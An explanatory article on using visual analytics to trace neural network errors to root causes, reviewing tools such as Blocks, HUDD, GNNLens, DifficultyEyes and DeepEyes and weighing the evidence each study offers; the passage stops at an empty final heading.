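# Finding the root causes of neural network errors with visual analytics

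## What does it mean to find the root cause of a network's error?

A neural network computes its output from a large set of numbers that a training procedure, not a programmer, chooses, which makes its mistakes hard to trace. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually step through the code to find the wrong line. A network that mistakes a red panda for a koala has no wrong line, because it runs the same multiplications and additions for its right and wrong answers. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) describes a debugging system of that name and notes that such models often have no definite connection between an error and its source. The paper defines debugging as finding and fixing errors in a model's architecture, behaviour or training data.

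Visual analytics, one way to conduct that search, combines automated analysis with interactive displays so that a person can explore what a network computes and trace an error to a root cause. A root cause is a property of the data, the architecture or the learned parameters whose correction removes a class of errors. Correcting a single error is not enough, because a network trained on one misclassified photograph of a red panda until it gets that photograph right may still mistake the next red panda for a koala.

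### From a photograph to a prediction

Researchers built most of the founding systems in this field for convolutional neural networks, long the standard for images. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) is a teaching tool built around a very small one, Tiny VGG, which sorts colour photographs of 64 by 64 pixels into ten classes, including koala, red panda, ladybug, pizza and school bus.

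A photograph enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer holds ten filters. A filter is a learned pattern detector, here a block of weights three pixels wide and three high that covers all three colour grids and slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the 27 values under the filter by its 27 weights, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. A function called ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero:

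activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₇x₂₇ + b)

The activation is large where the image patch matches the filter's pattern. A filter of this size fits into 62 by 62 positions, so its activations form a 62 by 62 grid, called a feature map or channel. Ten filters give ten maps. The filters of the next layer slide over all ten maps at once, so they respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. Wang and colleagues explain that in networks of this kind, early layers extract simple features such as edges, and later layers extract more complex ones such as car headlights. After every second convolutional layer, a pooling layer shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in every two by two block. After four convolutional layers and two pooling layers, ten maps of 13 by 13 remain.

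Tiny VGG then strings these 1,690 values into one list. For each class the output layer takes a weighted sum of the list, which gives a raw score *z*, and a function called softmax turns the ten scores into shares that add up to one:

share of class c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a red panda in a tree a score of 4 for koala, 3 for red panda and 0 for everything else. The shares come to about 66 percent for koala and 24 percent for red panda, so the network wrongly predicts koala.

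Training sets the network's weights automatically. It starts from random values, runs batches of labelled photographs through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Tiny VGG has just under 20,000 weights, which is very few by current standards but still far too many to read.

Two more terms, "neuron" and "latent space", recur throughout the field. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" for the smallest unit of a network, one that computes a single activation from a weighted sum of its inputs. Others use the word more loosely. Wang and colleagues draw each whole feature map as one neuron, so a count of "neurons" in a convolutional layer may be a count of filters. A latent space is the space formed by using a layer's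 activations as coordinates. With the 1,690 values before the output layer, every photograph becomes a point in a space of 1,690 dimensions, and photographs that produce similar activations lie close together. Every layer has such a space, but the last one before the output matters most for many purposes because the output layer computes its scores only from those values.

### Four places where the cause may lie

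A wrong prediction is a symptom, and its cause may lie in the data and labels, the architecture, the learned representation, or a single component. Any of these could explain the misclassified red panda. The faults that follow are invented for illustration.

Perhaps every koala in the training photographs sits in a tree and every red panda walks on the ground. Foliage then appears only with the "koala" label, and nothing in the training data requires the network to separate the animal from the leaves. Mislabeling a batch of red pandas as koalas would do similar damage.

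The designer fixes the architecture before training, including the number of layers, the number of filters and the input size. At 64 by 64 pixels, the rings on a red panda's tail may be only a pixel or two wide, and pooling could blur them away before any later filter can respond to them, which more training photographs would not fix.

Or the rings survive and the photographs are varied enough, but the trained weights put every furry animal among leaves in the same region of latent space. This fault in the learned representation is spread over many filters, which may all look normal when an analyst inspects them one at a time.

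A narrower cause is a fault in a single component. For example, one filter in the last convolutional layer might respond to foliage, and the output layer might give its map a very large weight for "koala". The other nine filters separate the two animals well enough, but this one contribution outweighs theirs.

These places overlap because training derives the representation, and each filter in it, from the data. The foliage filter may have a large weight because the training data lacks photographs of red pandas in trees. Adding such photographs or reducing the weight might then fix the error, and either could count as correcting a root cause. Which one better deserves the name depends partly on how much each would fix. The missing photographs come earlier in the causal chain, and adding them would also help with any other filter that the same gap had distorted.

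### Why accuracy and loss curves cannot locate it

Tiny VGG correctly classifies 70.8 percent of its 500 validation photographs, which were held back from training. The set has 50 photographs for each of ten classes, and the network gets 146 wrong. Those errors could be spread evenly, 14 or 15 to a class, or they could be all 50 red pandas, all 50 ladybugs and 46 of the pizzas. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but a network with the second pattern plainly has a specific problem, while one with the first may not. A breakdown by class would reveal the failure on red pandas, but it would not rule out any of the four places where the cause could lie.

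Loss is a finer measure, but it has the same problem. For a classifier, it is usually the negative logarithm of the share that the correct class receives, about 1.4 for the red panda above. Training software averages this over many photographs, and the average doesn't show which ones raised it. Spinner and colleagues object that both measures aggregate so heavily that they hide the network's inner workings. Loss curves can still reveal overfitting, which means that the network fits its training examples too closely to do well on new ones. When this happens, loss keeps falling on the training photographs but rises on the validation set. Too few photographs or too many filters can produce this pattern, so the curves don't identify the cause.

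Accuracy and loss both measure agreement with the labels, which can be wrong. If a photograph of a koala is labelled "red panda", the correct prediction counts as an error, and a developer who tunes the network to raise its score is tuning it towards the wrong label.

### What visual analytics adds

*Visual Analytics* (2010), a chapter from the European research project VisMaster, gives the standard definition of visual analytics, which combines automated analysis with interactive visualisations to help people understand and reason about very large and complex datasets. The process is distinctive because it alternates between the two. An analyst runs an algorithm, inspects the result in a display, changes a setting or selects a subset, and runs the algorithm again. Neural networks need this approach because they produce so much data. The first layer of Tiny VGG alone produces 38,440 activations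 for each photograph, or about 19 million for the validation set, so a computer has to condense them before they are worth displaying.

Sacha, Stoffel and colleagues describe the human side of the process as a set of nested loops in *Knowledge Generation Model for Visual Analytics*. In the exploration loop, the analyst acts on the system and observes the result. Any interesting observation is a finding, including the absence of an expected pattern. In the verification loop, the analyst interprets findings in terms of the problem, forms a hypothesis, and returns to the system for evidence for or against it. In the outer loop, insights the analyst has come to trust become knowledge, which suggests new hypotheses.

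Suppose an analyst colours a picture of latent space by true class and finds a clump of red pandas among the koalas. This is a finding. All the photographs in the clump show trees, which suggests the hypothesis that the training set lacks red pandas in trees. If the hypothesis is right, red pandas on the ground should lie elsewhere in the picture, and a search of the training photographs should turn up few or no red pandas in trees. Either check could show that the hypothesis is wrong. Sacha and colleagues use almost the same example, and insist that an analyst who finds a cluster in a display should at first treat it as a hypothesis that still needs validation.

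Most systems place several displays side by side, for example a scatterplot of photographs, a table of predictions and a grid of feature maps. If the views are linked, a selection in one display applies to all the others. Heer and Shneiderman's *Interactive Dynamics for Visual Analysis* counts linked views among the basic tools of the field. Analysts often select by brushing, which means dragging a cursor that covers an area, the brush, across the marks of interest. Brushing the clump of red pandas would cut the table down to those photographs and switch the grid to the feature maps that they produce. The analyst can then check what else the photographs have in common, quickly enough to repeat the process dozens of times in an afternoon.

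The scatterplot is a projection of 1,690 dimensions onto a plane. Each photograph becomes a dot, and the layout is meant to preserve some property of the original arrangement. t-SNE converts distances in latent space into probabilities that one point is another's neighbour, then moves the dots until the corresponding probabilities on the plane match as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones, then pulls linked dots together and pushes others apart.

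de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, class both as methods that preserve neighbours, and point out that a reduction to so few dimensions typically distorts the data, which can mislead the eye. They defend such pictures as a source of hypotheses for separate testing, much as a microscope brings up things that someone must then explain. They also report that these pictures have exposed incorrect labels and duplicate samples in scientific datasets, which are faults of exactly the kind that belongs under data and labels.

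### From the first systems to the present

Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) note in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* that people were visualising neural networks well before deep learning became popular. Much of the recent work was influenced by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, whose method projected learned features back into pixels and also served as a debugging tool. Many techniques of that period produced static images, but interactive systems followed. The Deep Visualization Toolbox of 2015 displayed what individual neurons respond to in a live webcam picture, CNNVis of 2016 grouped neurons into clusters, and DeepEyes soon afterwards let developers watch a network during training. By 2023, La Rosa and colleagues had surveyed 67 systems. Spinner (2024), in *Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging*, still found that explanation methods often fail to connect errors with their root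 causes in the architecture. He also argued that large language models change the task because most of them share one architecture, the transformer, so the focus shifts to inputs and outputs. His own tool for these models displays the tree of alternative continuations behind a generated text. Other researchers have continued to study the models' internals, and in 2025 and 2026 some of them tried to trace wrong answers to particular components of a language model.

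### Three grades of support for a diagnosis

How much any of this proves depends on what the analyst does after the pattern appears.

A pattern in a display is the weakest evidence for a root cause. Even if the foliage filter is strongly active on all the misclassified red pandas, it may be just as active on red pandas that the network classifies correctly, or it may respond to leaves without affecting the output.

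The analyst can go further with an intervention such as ablation, which switches off part of the network. Here, the analyst sets the filter's feature map to zero and runs the same photographs again. If the prediction changes from "koala" to "red panda", the filter affected it. But the filter could still be passing on a fault from an earlier layer, and switching it off might ruin the network's results on real koalas.

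The strongest evidence for a suspected root cause is that correcting it makes the errors disappear on photographs that weren't used in the diagnosis, without causing many new errors elsewhere. If the training data has too few red pandas in trees, the analyst adds more of those photographs and retrains the network. An improvement still needs careful interpretation, because retraining changes every weight in the network and more photographs of any kind might have helped. A fair test would train a second copy with the same number of extra photographs of red pandas on the ground, then compare the two networks.

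The survey by La Rosa and colleagues suggests that published systems lean towards the weaker end. The researchers call for more confirmatory and what-if analysis, including changes to a model's internals, alongside exploratory analysis. Their selection of papers probably exaggerates the shortage, though, because they left out work focused on monitoring and improving a network's performance, which probably includes many of the repairs.

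## How are errors grouped so that a common cause shows?

A diagnosis usually starts with a list of wrong predictions. Tiny VGG's list has 146 photographs, and an analyst who examines them one at a time can invent a plausible explanation for each, such as a blurred koala or a ladybug on a red flower. Grouping the errors replaces these separate explanations with a few hypotheses, just as the cluster of red pandas in trees suggested a gap in the training set. The causes a group can reveal depend on the property that defines it, and the simplest property to use is the pair of classes that the network confused.

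### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Each cell counts the photographs with that combination, so correct predictions lie on the diagonal and every other cell counts one type of mistake. With ten classes, a person can read all 90 off-diagonal cells. The best-known ImageNet benchmark has 1,000 classes, so its matrix has 999,000 off-diagonal cells, but there are only 50,000 validation photographs to fill them. If the classes are in an arbitrary order, the mistakes appear scattered across the matrix.

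*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) presents Blocks, a system that depends on ordering the classes in the confusion matrix well. Reordering doesn't change the counts, but when similar classes sit next to each other, the confusions between them form dense squares along the diagonal. The order can come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, or from an algorithm that looks for squares in the matrix. In the networks the researchers examined, two squares held more than 98 percent of all mistakes. One covered natural objects such as plants and animals, and the other covered artifacts such as vehicles and devices. Smaller squares appeared inside them, including one for dog breeds.

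Mistakes inside a small square are expected, since the classes there are similar, but those outside the squares are odder. Blocks lets an analyst hide every cell with a count below ten to find the ones that recur. Many of these came from faults in the list of classes. ImageNet has one class for "missile" and another for "projectile, missile". It also has separate classes for mushrooms and for boletes, which are mushrooms, and for airplanes and wings. Retraining can't teach a network to separate two names for the same thing, so the remedy is to merge or redefine the classes. The researchers found such problems in about 5 percent of the classes. They suspect that few people had noticed because the usual score was top-5 error, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five best guesses.

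Finding single wrong labels requires a different filter. Alsallakh and colleagues looked for photographs where the network gave a very high probability to its own answer and a very low one to the label, and found, among others, a lion labelled "monkey".

They also found classes whose training photographs were too uniform in colour. When they converted the validation photographs to greyscale and ran them through GoogLeNet, an image classifier, accuracy fell by only 3 percent for wheeled vehicles but by 58 percent for tennis balls and 84 percent for lifeboats. Vehicles appear in many colours in the training set, while tennis balls and lifeboats each appear in one, so the network learned to depend on that colour. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in a matrix, because the researchers changed the suspected property and saw the errors appear. They suggest adding greyscale copies or examples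 in other colours to the training set.

The squares also led the researchers to modify AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. They measured which groups of classes each layer could already separate, then added branches to the network. Each branch takes the output of one convolutional layer and sorts the photograph into a broad group, with three groups at the first layer and more at later ones. Mistakes in the branches count towards the loss, so training pushes the early layers to separate the groups. The researchers removed the branches after training, so the final network was as complex as the original. Its error rate on first guesses was 34.33 percent, against 42.6 percent for standard AlexNet, and its top-5 error was 13.02 percent, against 19.6 percent.

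Alsallakh and colleagues credit all of this large gain to the class hierarchy. But the branches also feed an error signal straight into the early layers, which might help however the classes are grouped. Training the branches on random groups of classes would separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report such a test. Their experiment is therefore stronger evidence that adding branches helps than that the class hierarchy is the reason.

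### HUDD: grouping by what the network relied on

A single cause can produce errors in many cells of a confusion matrix, where they may be mixed with errors that have other causes. HUDD, short for Heatmap-based Unsupervised Debugging of DNNs (deep neural networks), therefore ignores the class labels and groups errors by the neurons that contributed to them. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues developed it with IEE, a supplier of car sensors, and describe it in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). One network in the study sorts pictures of a driver's eye into eight gaze directions. It misclassified 5,371 of 132,630 simulated test pictures, an accuracy of 95.95 percent.

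For each error, HUDD computes how much every neuron contributed to the network's answer, with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the score of the chosen class and divides that score backwards, layer by layer. Neuron *i* receives a share from each neuron *l* in the layer above it:

R_i = Σ_l (z_il / Σ_k z_kl) × R_l, where z_il = a_i × w⁺_il

Here R is relevance, a_i is the activation of neuron *i*, and w⁺_il is the weight of its connection to neuron *l* if that weight is positive, and zero otherwise. The sum over *k* covers all the neurons that feed *l*. If a neuron has a relevance of 6, and the two neurons that feed it contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 4 and 2.

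The relevances of all the neurons in a layer form a heatmap. For the eighth layer of AlexNet, the architecture the gaze network uses, the heatmap contains 43,264 numbers, one for each of 169 positions in 256 feature maps. HUDD rescales these numbers to between zero and one, then measures the distance between two pictures as the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps. A small distance means that the network reached both wrong answers through largely the same neurons, even if the pictures look different.

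HUDD then clusters the pictures. Each picture starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters. To choose the number of clusters, HUDD computes a weighted average of the distances within them and picks the number beyond which more clusters barely lower that average. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters.

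The gaze network's errors were grouped into 16 clusters, so an engineer who looks at five pictures from each inspects 80 pictures instead of 5,371. In two of the clusters that Fahmy and colleagues illustrate, the pupil is barely visible, because the eye is closed or the simulator has put the head in an unlikely position. Two others contain pictures with gaze angles close to the border between two directions. In a fifth, the eye looks straight ahead, and the network has no class for that. Its outputs for these pictures vary, for instance between "top centre" and "top left", so a confusion matrix would have scattered them across columns. It would also have put some of them in the same column as borderline pictures wrongly classified as "top centre".

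These causes need different repairs. *HUDD* (Fahmy, Pastore and Briand, 2022) recommends retraining for borderline cases and gaps in the training set. Closed eyes and eyes that look straight ahead need new output classes, and the unlikely head positions need a better simulator.

HUDD automates much of the retraining. Engineers collect new pictures without labels, and the software assigns each one to the cluster that contains the most similar known error, up to a quota based on the cluster's share of the original errors. For the gaze network, it picked 1,615 of 72,500 pictures, and only those would need labels. It then duplicates pictures from the smaller clusters until all clusters are the same size, so that rare causes get as much weight as common ones. Training continues on the old and new pictures together. The engineer's inspection doesn't affect the selection, so it can include pictures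 of eyes looking straight ahead, even though they can't teach the network a class that its output layer lacks.

### How well HUDD's clusters and retraining performed

The simulator records the settings behind every picture, so the researchers could check the clusters against those settings instead of relying on impressions. In every gaze cluster, at least one setting, such as gaze angle or eye openness, had no more than half its variance among all the errors. The researchers also listed in advance the values likely to cause trouble, such as the angles that separate two gaze directions. They counted a cluster as explained if the variance of one of the listed settings was cut by half and its average was close to a listed value. By this test, they explained 13 of 15 gaze clusters (the paper elsewhere counts 16), 15 of 17 clusters for a network that classifies head poses, and 8 of 14 for one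 that detects closed eyes. The test is loose for gaze angles, because the borders are 45 degrees apart and an average within 11.25 degrees of one counts as close, which includes half of all possible angles.

The retraining test had a better control. Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two baselines that used the same number of newly labelled pictures, drawn at random. One baseline added only the pictures the network got wrong, and the other added the whole sample. They ran each comparison ten times. The accuracies below are percentages on the test set, and the last column gives HUDD's lead over the better baseline in percentage points.

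| Task of the network | Before | After HUDD | After the better baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 96.23 | 95.80 | 0.43 |
| Closed eyes | 88.03 | 94.41 | 92.33 | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07 | 68.13 | 66.73 | 1.40 |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99 | 75.23 | 73.83 | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 93.03 | 92.73 | 0.30 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12 | 97.04 | 96.67 | 0.37 |

HUDD beat random selection every time, but most of the improvement came from having more data. The head-pose network gained 24 points with pictures chosen by HUDD and almost 23 with pictures chosen at random. The new pictures included two face models that were not in its original training data, which would help regardless of how the pictures were chosen. Comparing only the "before" and "after" columns would therefore greatly overstate how much the clusters helped.

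The clusters were also incomplete, although the researchers wrote that HUDD found all the distinct root causes. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) introduces a later method, SAFE, and measures the share of known troublesome values that each method's clusters cover. HUDD covered 71 percent for gaze, 50 percent for closed eyes and 60 percent for head pose. SAFE's medians were 92, 65 and 80 percent.

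### Errors in a network of linked items

A graph neural network classifies items with links between them, such as papers that cite one another. It combines each item's features with those of its neighbours, so an error can come from either source. *GNNLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) separates the two by training two extra networks, one given only the links and the other only the features. It also computes several properties for each item, such as the share of its neighbours that are in its class and whether most of the nearest training items are in that class. The display gives each property an axis and draws bands between the axes. The width of a band shows how many items have a particular pair of values. Clicking a band selects those items, for example all the errors whose nearest training items belong to another class.

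One of the paper's co-authors tried the system on 7,650 photography products sold by Amazon. Links join products that the same customer bought, and the features record which words occur in the reviews. The network misclassified 677 products and did worst on class 7. That class had few training examples, but the analyst doubted that this explained the errors, because class 0 also had few and the network classified most of it correctly.

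For 355 of the 369 products in class 0, most of the nearest training products had the right class, but this was not true for 264 of the 331 products in class 7. Most of these training products were at most two links away, close enough to affect the prediction, so products in class 7 were getting much of their information from other classes. Their own features were little help. The features-only network classified every training product in class 7 correctly but every test product in that class wrongly, which suggests that it had memorised the training examples. The analyst proposed giving class 7 more weight in the loss, but the case includes no retrained network to test the idea.

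A second case concerned 2,810 machine-learning papers. The analyst, another co-author, selected errors where the nearest papers by citation supported the label but the papers with the most similar abstracts did not. One of these papers, "Equivalence of Linear Boltzmann Chains and Hidden Markov Models", was labelled "Neural Networks", but its abstract contained the words "markov", "model" and "chain", and the network had predicted "Probabilistic Methods". The analyst concluded that the label was wrong. He may be right, but either label is defensible because Boltzmann machines are a type of neural network.

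### Hard images and easy ones

When the correct answer is itself open to dispute, an error is weak evidence of a fault in the network. Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore sort images by how difficult they are as well as by whether the network got them right. They measure difficulty in three ways:

- For people, it is how far human annotators disagree with the official label. The test set, CIFAR-10H, has 51 human annotations for each of its 10,000 images.
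- For the data, it is the share of the most similar training images, compared pixel by pixel, that have a different label.
- For the model, it is prediction depth. At each layer, the nearest training images in latent space vote on the class, and the depth is the number of layers it takes before the vote settles on the network's final answer.

DifficultyEyes lets an analyst select images by any combination of the three difficulty measures. When an image is easy on all three but the network gets it wrong, the researchers' taxonomy attributes the error to spurious patterns or to learned features that don't match the task. One example is a truck without a cab, for which the vote settled on "ship" very early. Another is an airplane seen directly from the side, with its wings hidden, while most of the similar airplanes in the training set appear at an oblique angle. More photographs of unusual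 views might well fix both errors.

By contrast, the taxonomy classes an error as "likely irreducible" if the image is hard both for people and by the data measure. If 51 people split over whether a blurry animal is a cat or a dog, adding a thousand clear photographs of cats won't resolve their disagreement. The developer could accept the error, or replace the single label with the proportions in which people answered. Both errors might sit in the same cell of a confusion matrix, which wouldn't show that they need different treatment.

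The taxonomy also covers correct predictions. Some images that people found hard had near-copies in the training set, and the network got them right early and with too much confidence. Meng and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, which a list of errors would not show.

The measure of human difficulty compares people's answers with the official label, so a wrong label can make an easy image seem hard. If an image clearly shows a lion but is labeled "monkey", everyone disagrees with the label and the image counts as very hard. An analyst would have to check whether the annotators agree with one another to see that the label needs correcting.

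DifficultyEyes is an early tool. It has been tested on one network with 89.93 percent accuracy, and user evaluations are left to future work. AttributionScanner, a 2025 system cited in the same paper, looks for problem subsets of the data without needing descriptive metadata.

### A shared property may not be the cause

All these methods find properties that errors share, but a shared property may not have caused the errors. Fraternali, Milani and colleagues (2022) survey 29 diagnosis tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs, and describe this approach as studying how the model's response correlates with properties of the input. Looking inside the network, as HUDD does, gives the analyst better groups, but the analyst still has to work out what caused the errors in each group.

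A feature that most errors in a group share may not be their cause, as a case in *ScrutinAI* (Haedecke, Mock and Akila, 2022) shows. The tool filters errors by metadata, and it was used on a network that detects pedestrians in simulated street scenes. Haedecke, Mock and Akila selected the pedestrians that the network had missed although the metadata put them in the most safety-critical category and marked them as unobstructed. There were 40, and all but four stood at the edge of the image, but this didn't show that the network was weak there. Most of those pedestrians were cut off by the frame and barely visible, so the fault lay in the annotations that ranked them as critical. The network was at fault for other misses in the selection, which were of large, visible pedestrians, including one in the middle of the picture.

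Comparing errors with correct predictions rules out some false explanations. HUDD doesn't make this comparison when it forms clusters, because it processes only the errors. A comparison with class 0 did keep the Amazon analyst from wrongly attributing errors to a shortage of examples. But a property can be more common among errors without causing them, as when a background often appears with a class. Another system, ESCAPE, is meant to expose spurious concepts of this kind.

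In HUDD's head-pose results, the researchers' list of troublesome values did not explain two clusters, both of which showed faces with visible white teeth. No training picture had visible teeth, and Fahmy and colleagues suggest that the teeth caused the errors because they stand out in a grey image. That is plausible, but every test picture also showed a face model that was absent from the training data, so something else about the new face may have caused the errors in poses or expressions that happened to show teeth. Rendering the same pictures with the mouth closed would test this directly.

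## How can one tell that a filter is useless or a layer too large?

Grouping errors starts from wrong predictions and works back towards a cause. An analyst can also start inside the network and look for useless filters or for parts of images that no filter picks up. In *DeepEyes*, Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues (2018) describe a system of that name that supports this search during training. They built it because designing a network was largely trial and error. A designer would change the number of filters in a layer, retrain the network for hours or even weeks, and only then find out whether the change had helped.

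### Five tasks and a sample of patches

After discussions with machine-learning experts, the researchers settled on five tasks for someone who watches a network train:

- Find layers that have become stable, since only these are worth a detailed look.
- Find degenerated filters, which respond to no input or to every input.
- Find patterns that no filter detects, which may mean that the network needs more filters or layers.
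- Find oversized layers, which contain filters that the network doesn't use.
- Find layers that the network could do without, or places where it needs another one.

All five depend on knowing what each filter responds to. A filter's weights are hard to interpret, but a person can usually recognise what is in the image patch that activates it. This patch is three pixels wide in the first layer of Tiny VGG and larger in deeper layers, because each value in their input maps already covers several pixels.

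At each training iteration, DeepEyes takes random patches from the current batch of images, sized to suit each layer, and records the activation of every filter on every patch. By default, the patches cover at least half of each image. Using patches lets DeepEyes handle convolutional layers, which apply each filter at many positions. An earlier technique for comparing filters worked only in fully connected layers, where each filter takes in the whole image.

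### When a layer is ready to inspect

The Perplexity Histogram serves the first task. For each patch, DeepEyes divides the activation of every filter by the sum over the layer, so that the results are shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to one. It then computes their perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

For a layer with four filters, three patches might give these results:

| Activations | Shares | H | Perplexity |
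|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 1.5 | about 2.83 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 4 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of filters that share the response to a patch. In a layer with four filters, a value of 1 means that only one filter responds, and a value of 4 means that all four respond equally. One histogram counts the sampled patches at each level of perplexity, and a second shows increases since the last update in green and decreases in red. If the patches move left, toward lower perplexity, the layer is becoming more specific. When they stop moving, the layer has probably finished learning.

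Layers stabilize at different times. In a network for handwritten digits, after 10 iterations the first layer had begun to move left while the second moved right, because the second layer's inputs were changing. After 300 iterations, the first layer was stable and the second was still moving slightly.

A stable histogram is only a reason to inspect the layer more closely. The perplexity calculation converts activations to shares, which discards their strength, so four activations of 0.01 have the same perplexity as four activations of 1. It also treats each patch separately. If the same filter were the only active one on every patch, every patch would get the best possible score of 1, even though the layer's output would barely distinguish one patch from another.

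### Dead filters and filters that are always on

An analyst could spot that layer in the Activation Heatmap. It draws each filter as a cell, coloured by either the filter's maximum activation on any sampled patch or its frequency of activation. The frequency is the share of patches on which the filter exceeds half of the highest activation reached by any filter in the layer. If the strongest filter peaks at 10, a filter counts as active on a patch when its output is above 5. The cell shrinks if the filter hasn't come within 80 percent of its own maximum for some time, because a filter that was active early in training can die later, leaving its recorded maximum out of date.

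Pezzotti and colleagues regard dead filters and filters that are active on every patch as equally uninformative. For dead filters this is true almost by definition, since their feature maps contain only zeros. A filter that is active on every patch carries no information only if its output is also constant. If its output ranges from 5.5 on dark patches to 9.5 on bright ones, for example, it still measures brightness. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) makes the related point that a ReLU neuron that is always active acts as a linear element, passing on its weighted sum without ever cutting it off at zero.

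The threshold can also make a useful filter look useless. A filter that peaks at 4 would have a frequency of zero in this layer, but the next layer could still depend on it through a large weight.

### The Input Map and the Filter Map

In the Input Map, every dot is a patch, coloured by the label of the image it comes from. A projection places two patches close together if the previous layer's activations for them are similar, so the layout reflects the layer's input. Over the dots, DeepEyes draws black circles sized by the layer's output, either for one chosen filter or for whichever filter responds most strongly.

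The combination makes several faults visible. A dead filter produces no circles, and a filter that covers most of the map is not selective. A region where even the strongest response is tiny contains patterns that the layer doesn't detect, and the analyst can brush it to see the patches. If the colours already form separate groups, earlier layers have separated the classes, and the layer may be unnecessary. The projection method is HSNE, a faster relative of t-SNE, because t-SNE can take dozens of minutes on data of this size.

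The Filter Map has a dot for each filter and places filters with similar responses together. It measures their similarity with a weighted version of the Jaccard index, which divides what two filters have in common by what they cover between them:

similarity of filters i and j = Σ min(a_i, a_j) / Σ max(a_i, a_j)

Both sums run over all sampled patches. Suppose filter A has activations of 3, 0 and 1 on three patches, and filter B has 2, 1 and 1. The smaller values on each patch add up to 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 and the larger ones to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the similarity is 3/5. Each filter's dot has the colour of the label that activates the filter most, and is larger if the filter strongly favours that label. Many dots crowded into one spot suggest that the layer is too large.

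However, this measure depends on scale. A filter C with activations of 6, 0 and 2 detects the same pattern as A at twice the strength, but their similarity is only 4/8, lower than that of A and B. The next layer could make C equivalent to A by halving a weight, so some duplicate filters will appear apart on the map.

DeepEyes was designed for use during training, but only its red and green bars and shrinking cells need a network that is still changing. The heatmap, the Input Map and the Filter Map need only a network and images, so they would work just as well on a trained network.

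### A digit network with filters to spare

The researchers' main example is the small digit classifier supplied with Caffe, a software library for deep learning. It has two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 filters, followed by two fully connected layers with 500 and 10. The MNIST dataset provides 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for validation.

After 100 iterations, 10 of the 20 filters in the first layer had very low maximum activations, and several others were highly active on every input. The labels were completely mixed in the Input Map, which is normal for such an early layer and is why Pezzotti and colleagues object to systems that cluster early neurons by label. Brushing a region of weak response showed patches of blank background, which no filter detected or needed to detect.

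The second convolutional layer looked better used, with each filter active in its own part of the map. In the first fully connected layer, most filters formed groups associated with a digit, but there was no group for 5, and a filter associated with 5 also responded strongly to 3. The researchers concluded that the network needed its last layer to finish separating the digits. They also found duplicate and dead filters among the fully connected layer's 500.

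They therefore cut the first layer from 20 filters to 10 and the first fully connected layer from 500 to 100. After 2,000 iterations, both the original and the smaller network were correct on 98.2 percent of images.

This shows that the network was larger than it needed to be. It is weaker evidence that the displays helped the researchers choose the right places to cut, because they don't report what happens when a network is trimmed elsewhere. MNIST is easy enough that many smaller networks might have matched the original.

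### A missed pattern and an unnecessary layer

Pezzotti and colleagues then turned to AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers of 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters and three fully connected layers of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000. A standard Caffe example takes a version trained to recognise objects, gives it a new output layer with 20 filters, one for each image style, such as "Romantic" or "Vintage", and trains it further. After 100,000 iterations, which take more than seven hours, the network classifies only 34.5 percent of test images correctly.

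The first layer needed no repair because its detectors for edges and colours are as useful for styles as for objects. In the fifth layer, the Perplexity Histogram showed a growing number of patches that activated no filter. The researchers used the Input Map to trace these patches to images labelled "Geometric Composition", which have large areas of uniform colour. They explain that the original training images included nothing similar, so the network had never learned suitable filters. They also found a filter for human faces, which is of little use for distinguishing styles because faces appear in many of them.

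The case ends with that diagnosis. The researchers don't report whether "Geometric Composition" had a higher error rate than other styles, or whether new filters in the fifth layer raised the accuracy.

Veta and colleagues trained a network to recognise dividing cells, known as mitotic figures, which pathologists count to judge how aggressive a tumour is. The network had four convolutional layers with 8, 16, 16 and 32 filters, a fully connected layer with 100, and an output layer with 2. The Input Map for the fully connected layer shows what that layer receives, and the two classes were already well separated there, so the last convolutional layer must have separated them. Pezzotti and colleagues removed the fully connected layer, connected the output directly to the last convolutional layer and retrained the network. Accuracy on the test set stayed at 95.9 percent, and the network made predictions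 much faster.

When they contacted Veta and colleagues, they learned that the other team had reached the same conclusion after several blind modifications. This is better support than most demonstrations of this kind have, because it came from people who hadn't used the display. But accuracy was the only score in the comparison, so the smaller network could have missed more dividing cells and raised fewer false alarms with the same accuracy.

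### Removing filters layer by layer

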